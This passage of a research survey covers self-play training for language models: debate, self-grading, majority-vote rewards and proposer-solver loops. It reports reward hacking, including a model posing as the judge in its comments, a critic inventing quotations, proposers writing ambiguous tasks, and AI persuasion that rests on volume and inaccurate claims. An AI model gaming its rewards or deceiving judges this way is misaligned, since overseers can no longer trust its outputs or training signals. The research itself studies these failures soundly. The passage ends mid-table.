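The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two results are not statistically significant. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked its objections. A critic can make checking easy by supplying an input on which the program fails. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections instead of checking them. With only five pairs, the study cannot determine whether success depended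 on the critic's advantage, the judge's checking, or the models' general ability. Further rounds of argument again made no measurable difference.

Debate may help human judges even where it does not help language-model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy had no significant effect. But each question had only two possible answers, so even after the debate, participants did little better than chance.

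The results for language-model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate than the human participants did. Carro and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, who argue that dishonest debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but no form of group judgment significantly helped the language models.

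### Training a solver and a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained debaters to win in a setting without hidden text, which none of the experiments described so far had done. It used mathematics problems and a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which played two roles. As Alice, the model solved a problem, and as Bob, it criticized the solution. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training, then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

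In a comparison run without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments in which she pretended to be the judge. About 90 percent of her solutions did this by the time training was 30 percent complete. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it. The best scores on unseen problems were 72.6 percent without Bob, 74.7 percent with him, and 77.3 percent when a program that knew the correct answers supplied the reward.

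The gain of about 2 points is small, but avoiding the later decline may matter more. When nobody knows the right answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training. The researchers also paired earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob and found no sign of the cycling that can occur in rock-paper-scissors.

Bob also fooled the judge. In preliminary runs, his critiques kept getting longer, and he won almost every game because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers had to limit him to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the weaker judge more accurate, which the extra rounds in the earlier experiments had not done.

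In another test, which bears on whether honesty has the advantage, the researchers rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not Alice was right. Bob improved slowly, although a separate test showed that he could learn to recognize correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that convincing this judge of the truth is harder to learn than exploiting its blind spots. They now expect debaters to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

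In 2026, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics, with less encouraging results. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly won with false objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that this experiment used easier problems and restricted the length of the model's reasoning. We do not yet know which differences matter, or whether either result applies to questions without a definite answer.

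### Are people too easy to persuade?

A human judge might have the same weakness for long, confident arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI that argued for it.

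The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the topics in advance and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did, relative to a neutral conversation. The effects on opinions mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points.

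The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters' messages. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated with how strongly people felt that the speaker had made things up.

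This is a problem for any method in which people hear from one AI system and reward it for being convincing. It does not show that a false answer would beat a true one in a debate, because nobody argued the other side. An equally persuasive opponent could point out false claims and make just as many of its own. The participants were also giving opinions on policy rather than trying to identify a correct answer, and they had no checked quotations. In Khan and colleagues' reading task, people with such quotations picked the right answer 88 percent of the time after hearing both sides.

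Designers can remove the advantage of saying more by giving both debaters the same word limit, as Khan and colleagues did. But some false arguments are still more convincing than true ones of the same length. Self-play would search for those arguments over many thousands of debates. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues tested human judges against debaters trained this way.

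## Models that grade their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model judge its own answers, whereas the debate experiments used a person or a separate model as the judge. The model has no opponent, but as in self-play, each version produces the training data for the next. The reward is intrinsic, meaning it comes from the model's own outputs rather than from game rules, a program or a person.

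### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues began with some human data. They trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The loop then had five steps:

1. Write new prompts. A separate, fixed model does this.
2. Answer them. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. Grade the answers. The same model gives each answer up to five points according to a written rubric. It does this three times, and the program averages the results.
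4. Train. The program pairs the answers with the highest and lowest grades. An algorithm called direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the better-graded answer more likely relative to the other.
5. Repeat with the updated model.

After one round, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers in 55.5 percent of comparisons and the starting model's in 11.7 percent, with the rest tied. A second round brought a similar gain. The researchers' own blind comparisons agreed with GPT-4's. However, the average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, which may have influenced the ratings. Gains in mathematics, coding and reasoning were small, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent.

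The model also became slightly better at grading. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7 to 81.7 percent over the two rounds. But training on human-ranked grading examples had already raised it from 65.1 to 78.7 percent, so most of the total improvement came from human data.

### The generation-verification gap

Training with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ toward the current policy $\pi$ multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by $\exp(\hat{r}(y)/\lambda)$ and then rescales, as in piKL. Here, however, $\hat{r}(y)$ is the model's own grade, so probability moves toward answers that the model already rates highly. An answer with zero probability under $\pi$ stays at zero, however good it is.

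A model's grades for its own answers may contain no new information. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the current model. With $\lambda = 1$, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives a wrong answer 62.5 percent of the time and the right one 37.5 percent, one round raises the wrong answer's probability to 73.5 percent.

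Self-grading helps only if the grades favour better answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap,

$$\text{gap} = J(\pi_{\text{graded}}) - J(\pi),$$

where $J$ is average quality and $\pi_{\text{graded}}$ is the model's distribution of answers after its own grades have filtered or reweighted them.

Suppose a model answers 40 percent of questions correctly, and as a grader it accepts 80 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Accepted right answers make up 32 percent of all answers and accepted wrong ones 18 percent, so 64 percent of accepted answers are right, a gap of 24 percentage points over the model's original accuracy. If the model accepted half of each kind, the gap would be zero, and training on the accepted answers would not change its accuracy. If it accepted 30 percent of right answers and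 80 percent of wrong ones, only 20 percent of accepted answers would be right, and training on them would make the model worse.

This kind of training strictly requires that the model accept its right answers more often than its wrong ones, although people often say that it works when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Meeting this requirement can be hard even for a good model. A model that is already 99 percent accurate can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining mistakes are probably subtle.

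To measure the gap, Song and colleagues had each model write 128 answers to each question and grade each answer once, then compared the accuracy of the accepted answers with that of all the answers. On two sets of mathematics problems, nearly every grading method gave the smallest models no positive gap, although these models could solve some of the problems. Medium and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned before grading, but some medium models did not when they only labelled answers correct or incorrect. With some grading methods, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew with the computation used in pretraining. When the researchers repeated the training, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, regardless of the model's size, and the answers became less diverse. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes at which self-grading starts to work may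 have changed.

### Rewarding the majority answer

A model can also grade its answers by counting votes. It answers the same question several times, and each answer earns a reward for agreeing with the others. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the reward is the share of answers that match.

Suppose each answer's reward is the share of answers that match it, and that of 16 answers, 10 agree on a wrong value and 6 give the right one. Each wrong answer earns 10/16 = 0.625 and each right answer 6/16 = 0.375. The average reward is about 0.53, so a method that compares each answer with the group average makes the wrong value more likely and the right one less likely. If the next 16 answers split 12 to 4, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, so the right answer is at a greater disadvantage, and training eventually removes it. In the first group, a reward based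 on the correct answer would have given 0 to the ten wrong answers and 1 to the six right ones.

Other researchers give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the majority and 0 to the rest. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained on this reward ends up giving only its initial majority answer, provided the majority does not change during training. If each round of training reached its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, the right answer in the example would fall from 37.5 percent to 18, 7.5 and then 3 percent in three rounds. Actual training takes smaller steps in the same direction.

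If the ten matching answers had been right, the same process would have taught the model to answer correctly every time. Voting can therefore make the model at most as accurate on the training questions as its initial majority votes.

He and colleagues checked this by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, using its confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already favoured, right or wrong. The effect on other questions was less predictable. In another test, they trained the model on problems where it mostly reinforced wrong answers, and it learned to solve two problems it had not trained on.

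### Early gains and later collapse

At first, rewarding the majority answer can work almost as well as training with correct answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on unseen competition problems. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. When trained on two of the sets, it matched a model trained with correct answers. When trained on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75 percent of the final accuracy of a model trained with correct answers.

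On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model began to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its answers all agreed, so its reward was near the maximum.

He and colleagues tried five intrinsic rewards and many training settings, and nearly all of them eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Different rewards led to different shortcuts. A reward that multiplied the probabilities of all the words favoured very short answers, while one that averaged the model's uncertainty over the words favoured repetition.

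The starting model also matters. By step 200, the rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B almost never matched the correct ones. For a version of the model that had been trained further beforehand, more than 80 percent of the rewards matched throughout training. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He et al. therefore suggest using a short run to choose a starting model, and say this needs no correct answers. But they define collapse by comparing the rewards with correct answers, so their method still requires them.

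### Why more questions can make it worse

He and colleagues found no collapse when they trained on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps, but always found it with 512 or more. Even when they chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, the model did not collapse and still improved on unseen problems. They suggest that a model trained on few problems memorizes the answers without changing much else.

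Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more specific explanation. In Ding's mathematical model, each of $N$ questions has two possible answers, and the preference between them on question $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + c v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that question alone, $v$ is a bias that all the questions share, and $c$ is how strongly the bias affects them. In a real model, $v$ could be a habit of preferring a certain number.

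Each $u_i$ learns from only one question, so its settling time grows in proportion to $N$. The shared bias learns from every question at once, and its growth rate depends on $c^2$ but not on $N$. With more questions, the bias therefore has more time to grow before the individual answers settle, and past a critical number of questions it makes all the answers the same. If the model is confident about each question from the start, the bias shrinks instead.

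Ding then tested this explanation on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, the theory's predictions of which runs would collapse, made from the untrained network, were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

### When the grader changes too

The proof by He and colleagues does not cover the written grades that Yuan and colleagues used. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of loop by measuring how often a model's grades of its own answers agreed with GPT-5's. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to give safe answers, and reversed some of its correct grades to see how much error the loop could tolerate. GPT-5 gave the original model's answers a quality score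 of 89.9 percent.

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 (percent) | Change in quality after three rounds (points) |
|---|---|
| 84.8 (no grades reversed) | +2.3 |
| 80.6 | +0.3 |
| 72.1 | −13.3 |
| 17.0 | −78.3 |

A grader that was right nearly three quarters of the time was therefore not accurate enough. The 80 percent threshold does not apply to every model, since a smaller Llama model had a different one.

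Much of the damage came from updating the grader along with the answers. Zhu and colleagues compared the usual loop with one that kept the original model as the grader. The first update was identical in both. After that, when initial agreement was 72.1 percent, quality fell by another 12.8 points in the usual loop but by only 0.1 points with the fixed grader.

Shafayat and colleagues had found something similar with majority votes. They recorded the original model's majority answers and used them throughout training, which was much more stable and reached about the same peak performance. But a grader that stays the same can still be wrong. In the debate experiments on mathematics, a model trained without a critic learned to fool a fixed judge by pretending to be the judge in its comments.

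### SPIN, where human answers always win

SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, also trains a model on answers from its previous version, but the model does not grade them. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, SPIN always treats a human answer as the winner and the previous version's answer as the loser. At the start of a round, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{human}}}\left[\nabla \ln \pi(y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \ln \pi(y)\right],$$

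where $\nabla \ln \pi(y)$ is the change in the network that makes answer $y$ more likely. The two terms cancel when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones.

If the pedestrians step right 90 percent of the time and the model does so 70 percent of the time, "right" is more common among the winners than the losers, so training makes the model step right more often. If the model steps right 95 percent of the time, training makes it do so less often. At 90 percent the model stops changing, even though it will still bump into people.

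### Preference games

Another family of methods sets up a genuine two-player zero-sum game. Two examples are Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, and self-play preference optimization (SPPO), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024. Two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability $P(y \succ y')$ that people would prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$. The first copy's payoff is

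$$u(y, y') = P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and the second copy's is the negative of this. The minimax theorem applies, so there is a policy that wins at least half the time against any other, as the preference model sees it.

The advantage of a game is clear when preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of the raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

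The usual alternative is a reward model that gives each answer a single score, with higher scores for answers that most people prefer. No three scores can represent this cycle. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores are equal. If the data contain more comparisons of A with B than of the other pairs, A gets the highest score, and a model trained to maximize the score always gives A, although two thirds of raters would prefer C. In the game, as in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time, and no other policy beats it more than half the time.

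If a single set of scores does fit people's preferences, the answer with the highest score beats all the others, and both methods choose it. The game also cannot correct a mistaken preference model. If the preference model wrongly gives a long, false answer a 60 percent chance of beating each alternative, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time.

### Is checking really easier?

Defenders of self-grading argue that checking an answer often takes less skill than producing it. To test this, He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 26, the solution $3 \times 7 + 5$ takes some searching to find but is easy to check.

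They trained two small models to solve these puzzles and grade their own solutions. Early in training, the grades became less accurate as the models found ways to exploit them, but accuracy then recovered and the models kept getting better at the puzzles. The models also did much better with this reward than with one based on confidence. He and colleagues call the self-given grade an external reward, like a grade from a program. But the model still does the checking, and checking an essay or a research plan takes more than arithmetic.

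How much better a model is at checking facts than producing them depends on how well it has learned them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts. The models could recognize a correct answer before they could produce it, and they remained better at recognizing answers after training on unrelated facts. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither produce nor check the facts with the least coverage, and could do both for those with the most. The gap appeared only for facts with intermediate coverage, so a model could learn to produce better answers from its own checking only for those facts.

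When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and retrained the models on the new one, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct, so their grades would not have helped them reject the outdated answer. In most of these tests, the researchers supplied the wrong answers, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to spot.

### Rubrics and occasional labels

A written rubric can bring in outside information, because its author decides what counts as a good answer. Yuan and colleagues compared two rubrics before teaching their model to grade. The model agreed with human rankings 65.1 percent of the time when it added a point for each quality an answer had, but only 26.6 percent of the time when it chose among five described levels of quality.

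Even a good rubric works only if the model can apply it. In He and colleagues' Countdown experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with one set of grading instructions but not with another, while a version trained to follow instructions learned with both. A rubric can also reward the wrong thing. Yuan and colleagues' rubric gave a point for answering comprehensively, which may have encouraged their model to write longer answers.

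Developers might also need only a few correct answers from people to avoid the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used the correct answers to those problems to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on other tests was close to its peak at that point. This method does not raise the peak, which on DAPO was well below what training with all the correct answers achieved.

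Correcting the grades themselves can help more. When Zhu and colleagues corrected some of their model's mistaken grades, its answer quality rose to 95.6 percent after three rounds, compared with 92.2 percent without corrections. The corrections relied on GPT-5's judgments. Zhu and colleagues did not test how few corrections would be enough, or whether people could supply them for questions that neither they nor GPT-5 can answer reliably.

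## Models that write their own problems, with and without an executor

Self-grading still needs somebody to supply the questions. In proposer-solver training, the model writes those too. One model, or two copies of it, takes two roles: the proposer writes tasks and the solver attempts them. A typical round has five steps:

1. Write a task. The proposer might write a short program and an input, and ask what the program will print.
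2. Check it. A verifier tests whether the task is valid and finds the right answer. For code, the verifier is an executor, which simply runs the program. A data gate admits valid tasks to the training pool and rejects the rest.
3. Attempt it. The solver answers the task $k$ times.
4. Score both roles. Each attempt earns the solver 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a share $s$ of the attempts are right, the proposer earns $1 - s$.
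5. Update both roles and repeat.

Designers reward the proposer for difficulty so that the tasks get harder as the solver improves, much as an equal opponent gets harder to beat in Go. But the proposer writes the task that determines both scores, while neither player in Go can change the rules.

### How a proposer can earn rewards for useless tasks

The solver's average reward $s$ and the proposer's reward $1 - s$ always add up to 1, so the players' interests are strictly opposed and the minimax theorem applies. The proposer's minimax policy is to write questions that have no correct answer, so it wins every time and the solver learns nothing. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) recognize this problem in their own game for training search agents.

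A common remedy is to pay the proposer nothing when $s$ is 0 or 1. The rewards then no longer add up to a constant, because both roles earn nothing if every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the proposer's average reward is

$$(1 - p) - (1 - p)^k.$$

The first term is the average of $1 - s$, and the second removes the reward for tasks on which all $k$ attempts fail. With $k = 8$, the reward peaks at about 0.65, when the solver succeeds on about one attempt in four.

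This rule still rewards some useless tasks. Suppose a program puts the names of three colours in a set and prints them as a list. Python can order the set differently each time it starts, so assume all six orders are equally likely. The executor runs the program once and records the result as the right answer. A solver that guesses evenly among the six orders matches it one time in six, which earns the proposer a reward of 0.60.

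| Task | Chance of success per attempt | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Question with no correct answer | 0 | 0 |
| Colour program | 1/6 | 0.60 |
| Adding up a very long list of digits | 1/4 | 0.65 |
| Useful problem the solver half understands | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| The same useful problem after practice | 9/10 | 0.10 |

The useful problem stops earning reward once the solver has learned it, but the colour program keeps earning reward because its output is unpredictable. An executor can catch most such programs by running them twice and rejecting any that give different results. The colour program would still pass one time in six. Requiring ten matching runs would cut that to about one in ten million, but repeated runs would not show that the long sum is pointless.

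### Tasks that Python can check

The best-known system of this kind is *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Each task involves a program, an input and an output. The solver sees two of these and must work out the third, but when it has to write the program, it gets several input-output examples and a short description. The executor rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The loop began with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

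The table shows the average of the models' coding and mathematics scores, in percent.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

On tasks similar to those in training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest model had levelled off. Most of the gain for the Qwen models was in mathematics, although they trained only on programs.

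Zhao and colleagues claim that their method, Absolute Zero, beats models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems. Their 7-billion-parameter coding model did score 1.8 points more than the best of those models, but it started from the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, while the other model started from the plain version. When Absolute Zero also started from the plain version, it scored about 46.8 percent, compared with the other model's 48.6. The method came close without using any human-written problems, but the choice of starting model accounts for its lead.

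### Tasks that Lean can check

Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose compiler can establish that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is worth proving. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines what a proposer does when only its theorems' proofs are checked.

They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 problems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. For every problem the solver had not yet solved, the proposer wrote a related one meant to be easier. The solver then attempted each problem eight times. The proposer's reward was zero for problems the solver never solved and for the easiest 30 percent, and $1 - s$ for the rest.

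With this reward alone, the proposer eventually wrote long theorems whose conclusions were many statements joined by "or". Late in training, more than 80 percent of its problems had such a conclusion, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the original problems, and its conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Proving "A or B or C" only requires proving one of the three, so the difficulty probably came from finding a provable statement among many rather than from the mathematics. The proposer was producing more solvable problems than before, but they did little to help with the original ones.

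Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third role, the Guide, played by a fixed copy of the starting model. It scores each new problem on how relevant it is to the unsolved problem and how simply it is stated, and the proposer's reward is multiplied by this score. Curves fitted to the results predict that the model would eventually solve 67.1 percent of the problems with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it, a small difference given that the prediction varied by 1.1 points when the researchers left out some of the data. Basing new problems on unsolved ones seems to have mattered more. When the researchers removed both this link and the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems.

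The full method kept making progress for 200 rounds, much longer than earlier experiments of this kind. By then the model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The comparison gives the smaller model an advantage, because it trained on these problems and got credit for any it had solved even once.

The solver can also stop the loop. One learning algorithm made the solver give nearly the same answer on all eight attempts at a problem, so it solved almost every problem either every time or never. The proposer then received no reward and could not improve.

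This loop uses a good deal of outside information besides the Lean compiler's output. People wrote the original problems. The researchers also read the proposer's work during a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions whenever they noticed a new flaw. The Guide therefore applies their judgment about what makes a good problem.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as a network in which related theorems are linked. They prove that if the network is well connected, a proposer that follows links at random is enough to make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. To discourage needlessly complicated theorems, they suggest choosing new ones that increase a measure of diversity. Like the Guide, this adds a standard for the problems themselves, which the solve rate does not provide.

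### Retrieved documents and majority votes

Search Self-play trains a model to answer questions by searching for information. A proposer starts with an answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that should lead to it. To check the question, the program gives a solver all the documents the proposer found, mixed with some irrelevant ones, and doesn't let it search. The question enters training only if the solver reaches the intended answer. The solver then has to find the answer by searching, without being given those documents, and the proposer's reward increases the more often the solver fails.

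This check removes questions unrelated to their supposed answers, but it can let through a question with several right answers. Suppose a question asks for a doctor who wrote a book about sailing, and it passes the check because the proposer's documents mention only one such doctor. If the solver then finds a different doctor who also wrote a sailing book, a language model comparing the answers will mark the solver's answer wrong, and the proposer will earn a reward for the ambiguity. Lu and colleagues report gains on a range of search benchmarks, both for models new to this kind of training and for models already trained as search agents.

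*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses no executor or documents. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct and favours questions near the limit of the solver's ability. A close vote may mean that the question is hard, that it is ambiguous, or that the solver tends to repeat the same mistake. The method is riskier than majority voting on fixed questions because it rewards the proposer for close votes, whatever their cause.

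R-Zero still improved the models over a short run. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning. According to their project page, the larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.8 points in general reasoning after three rounds, which is too few to show whether the gains last.

### What happens when the gate is removed

Researchers have mostly tried to stabilize these loops by changing the rewards. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu and colleagues argue that the gate matters more. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs that it wrote itself, and varied three parts of the loop:

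- The solver's reward was either grounded, meaning that an answer had to match the executor's output, or intrinsic, meaning that it depended on how many of the solver's 16 answers agreed.
- The proposer's reward was one minus the solve rate. The grounded version measured the solve rate against the executor's output, and the intrinsic version against the output that the proposer claimed its program would give.
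- The gate either admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice, or admitted everything in a readable format.

They repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operations, such as adding two numbers or taking the larger one. Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. The table gives accuracy on held-out tasks. Before training, it was 0.14 for Python and about 0.53 for the toy language.

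| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

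All three reward combinations tried with the gate on worked about equally well in Python. All four tried with it off failed almost completely, and the models also got worse at predicting inputs and writing code.

The two kinds of solver failed for different reasons. Without the gate, solvers trained on the intrinsic reward learned to agree on wrong answers, and within about 200 steps they earned nearly the maximum reward while getting almost nothing right. The same failure was milder in the toy language, so Python's quirks cannot be the only cause.

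Solvers with the grounded reward failed only in Python. There, the proposer filled the training pool with programs like the colour example, whose recorded output does little to predict what they will print next time. The toy language cannot express such programs, so solvers trained in it stayed close to their starting accuracy even without a gate. Pu and colleagues conclude that the ambiguous programs made the reward uninformative. That explains why the Python solvers stopped learning, but not why their accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero.

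The toy-language gains with the gate on are less certain than the collapses without it. Each test used 150 expressions, which gives a standard error of about 0.04, and the gains were only 0.07 to 0.10.

### When a better-informed proposer makes things worse

Pu and colleagues found that, without a gate, a solver with the intrinsic reward collapsed faster in Python when the proposer's reward used the executor than when it did not. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that the grounded proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to reach a consensus, and that nothing in the solver's reward required this consensus to be correct.

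The paradox concerns the speed of the collapse, since both runs ended near zero. In the toy language, the run with the grounded proposer ended with higher accuracy (0.38 versus 0.18), so it is unclear how general the effect is. The experiment does show that giving the proposer accurate information is not enough to protect a solver that never receives any.

### How much can the gate leak?

In another experiment, both rewards were intrinsic and the gate admitted a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected. Pu and colleagues call this share the leak rate.

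| Leak rate (percent) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Accuracy on Python output prediction is 0.674 |
| 5 | Accuracy is 0.668, but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training grows from 0.16 to 0.44 |
| 20 | Accuracy is 0.651 |
| 40 | Accuracy is 0.004, while an average over several kinds of test stays near its starting level |
| 70 | The average over several kinds of test falls below its starting level |

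A developer watching only the average score would have missed the collapse at 40 percent, and one watching only the training reward would also have missed the early warning at 5 percent, because the reward rises when the solver agrees with itself.

The share of bad tasks in the training pool depends on the proposer as well as on the gate's leak rate. Suppose only one in ten of the proposer's programs is valid and the leak rate is 40 percent. For every ten programs, the gate admits the valid one and an average of 3.6 of the nine invalid ones, so 78 percent of the admitted programs are invalid. The damage can therefore grow as the proposer gets worse, even if the gate stays the same.

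The researchers also tried a strict gate for 150 steps followed by a leak rate of 5 percent. Accuracy kept pace with the strictly gated run until step 400, then fell to 0.42 at step 450, compared with 0.67 for the strict gate. This is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where a 5 percent leak from the beginning did almost no harm. Results may vary a lot from run to run, so the exact thresholds are less certain than the overall pattern.

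### The gate is also a source of truth

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable whatever the reward. In their most striking example, accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.67 even though both rewards were intrinsic. But the gate in that run used the executor to run every program twice and threw out those that failed or gave inconsistent results, so the choice of training data still depended on the executor. In the only run that didn't use the executor for either the rewards or the gate, accuracy ended at 0.007.

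The solver did not learn from the executor which answers were right, so the improvement needs another explanation. Part of it may come from learning to answer in the expected format, since the starting accuracy of 14 percent is low for this kind of task. In a later experiment, an untrained coding model scored 51 percent on the benchmark from which Pu and colleagues took their test. Rewarding agreement can also reinforce correct answers when they are already the model's most common answers, as it does on fixed questions.

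The reported stability covers up to 700 steps. On fixed questions, the most stable settings tested by He and colleagues took longer than that to fail, so the gate may have prevented the fast collapse but not a slower one.

Learning also levelled off with the strict gate. Accuracy rose quickly for the first 160 steps, then more slowly as the solver practised on old tasks, and stopped rising after about step 440. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. Loosening the gate did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside the loop.

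### Paying the proposer for where a task moves the solver

Two tasks can be equally hard while only one teaches anything useful. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of what the solver would learn. It computes two gradients, which are lists of the small changes to the network that would make a given solution more likely. One comes from a verified solution to the proposed task, and the other from solutions to reference problems that represent the skill the designers want. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them,

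$$r = \frac{\langle g_{\text{task}}, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\|g_{\text{task}}\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|},$$

where $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ are the two gradients. Suppose the network had only two adjustable numbers and the reference gradient were (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) would earn 3/5, or 0.6, because learning it moves the solver partly in the right direction. A task with gradient (0, 5) would earn nothing, even if it were just as hard. As before, only tasks that the solver sometimes solves are eligible.

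The researchers tested this in Absolute Zero's coding loop with a 7-billion-parameter model. The reference consisted of 32 human-written mathematics problems, which neither role ever saw as tasks. These are average scores in percent:

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
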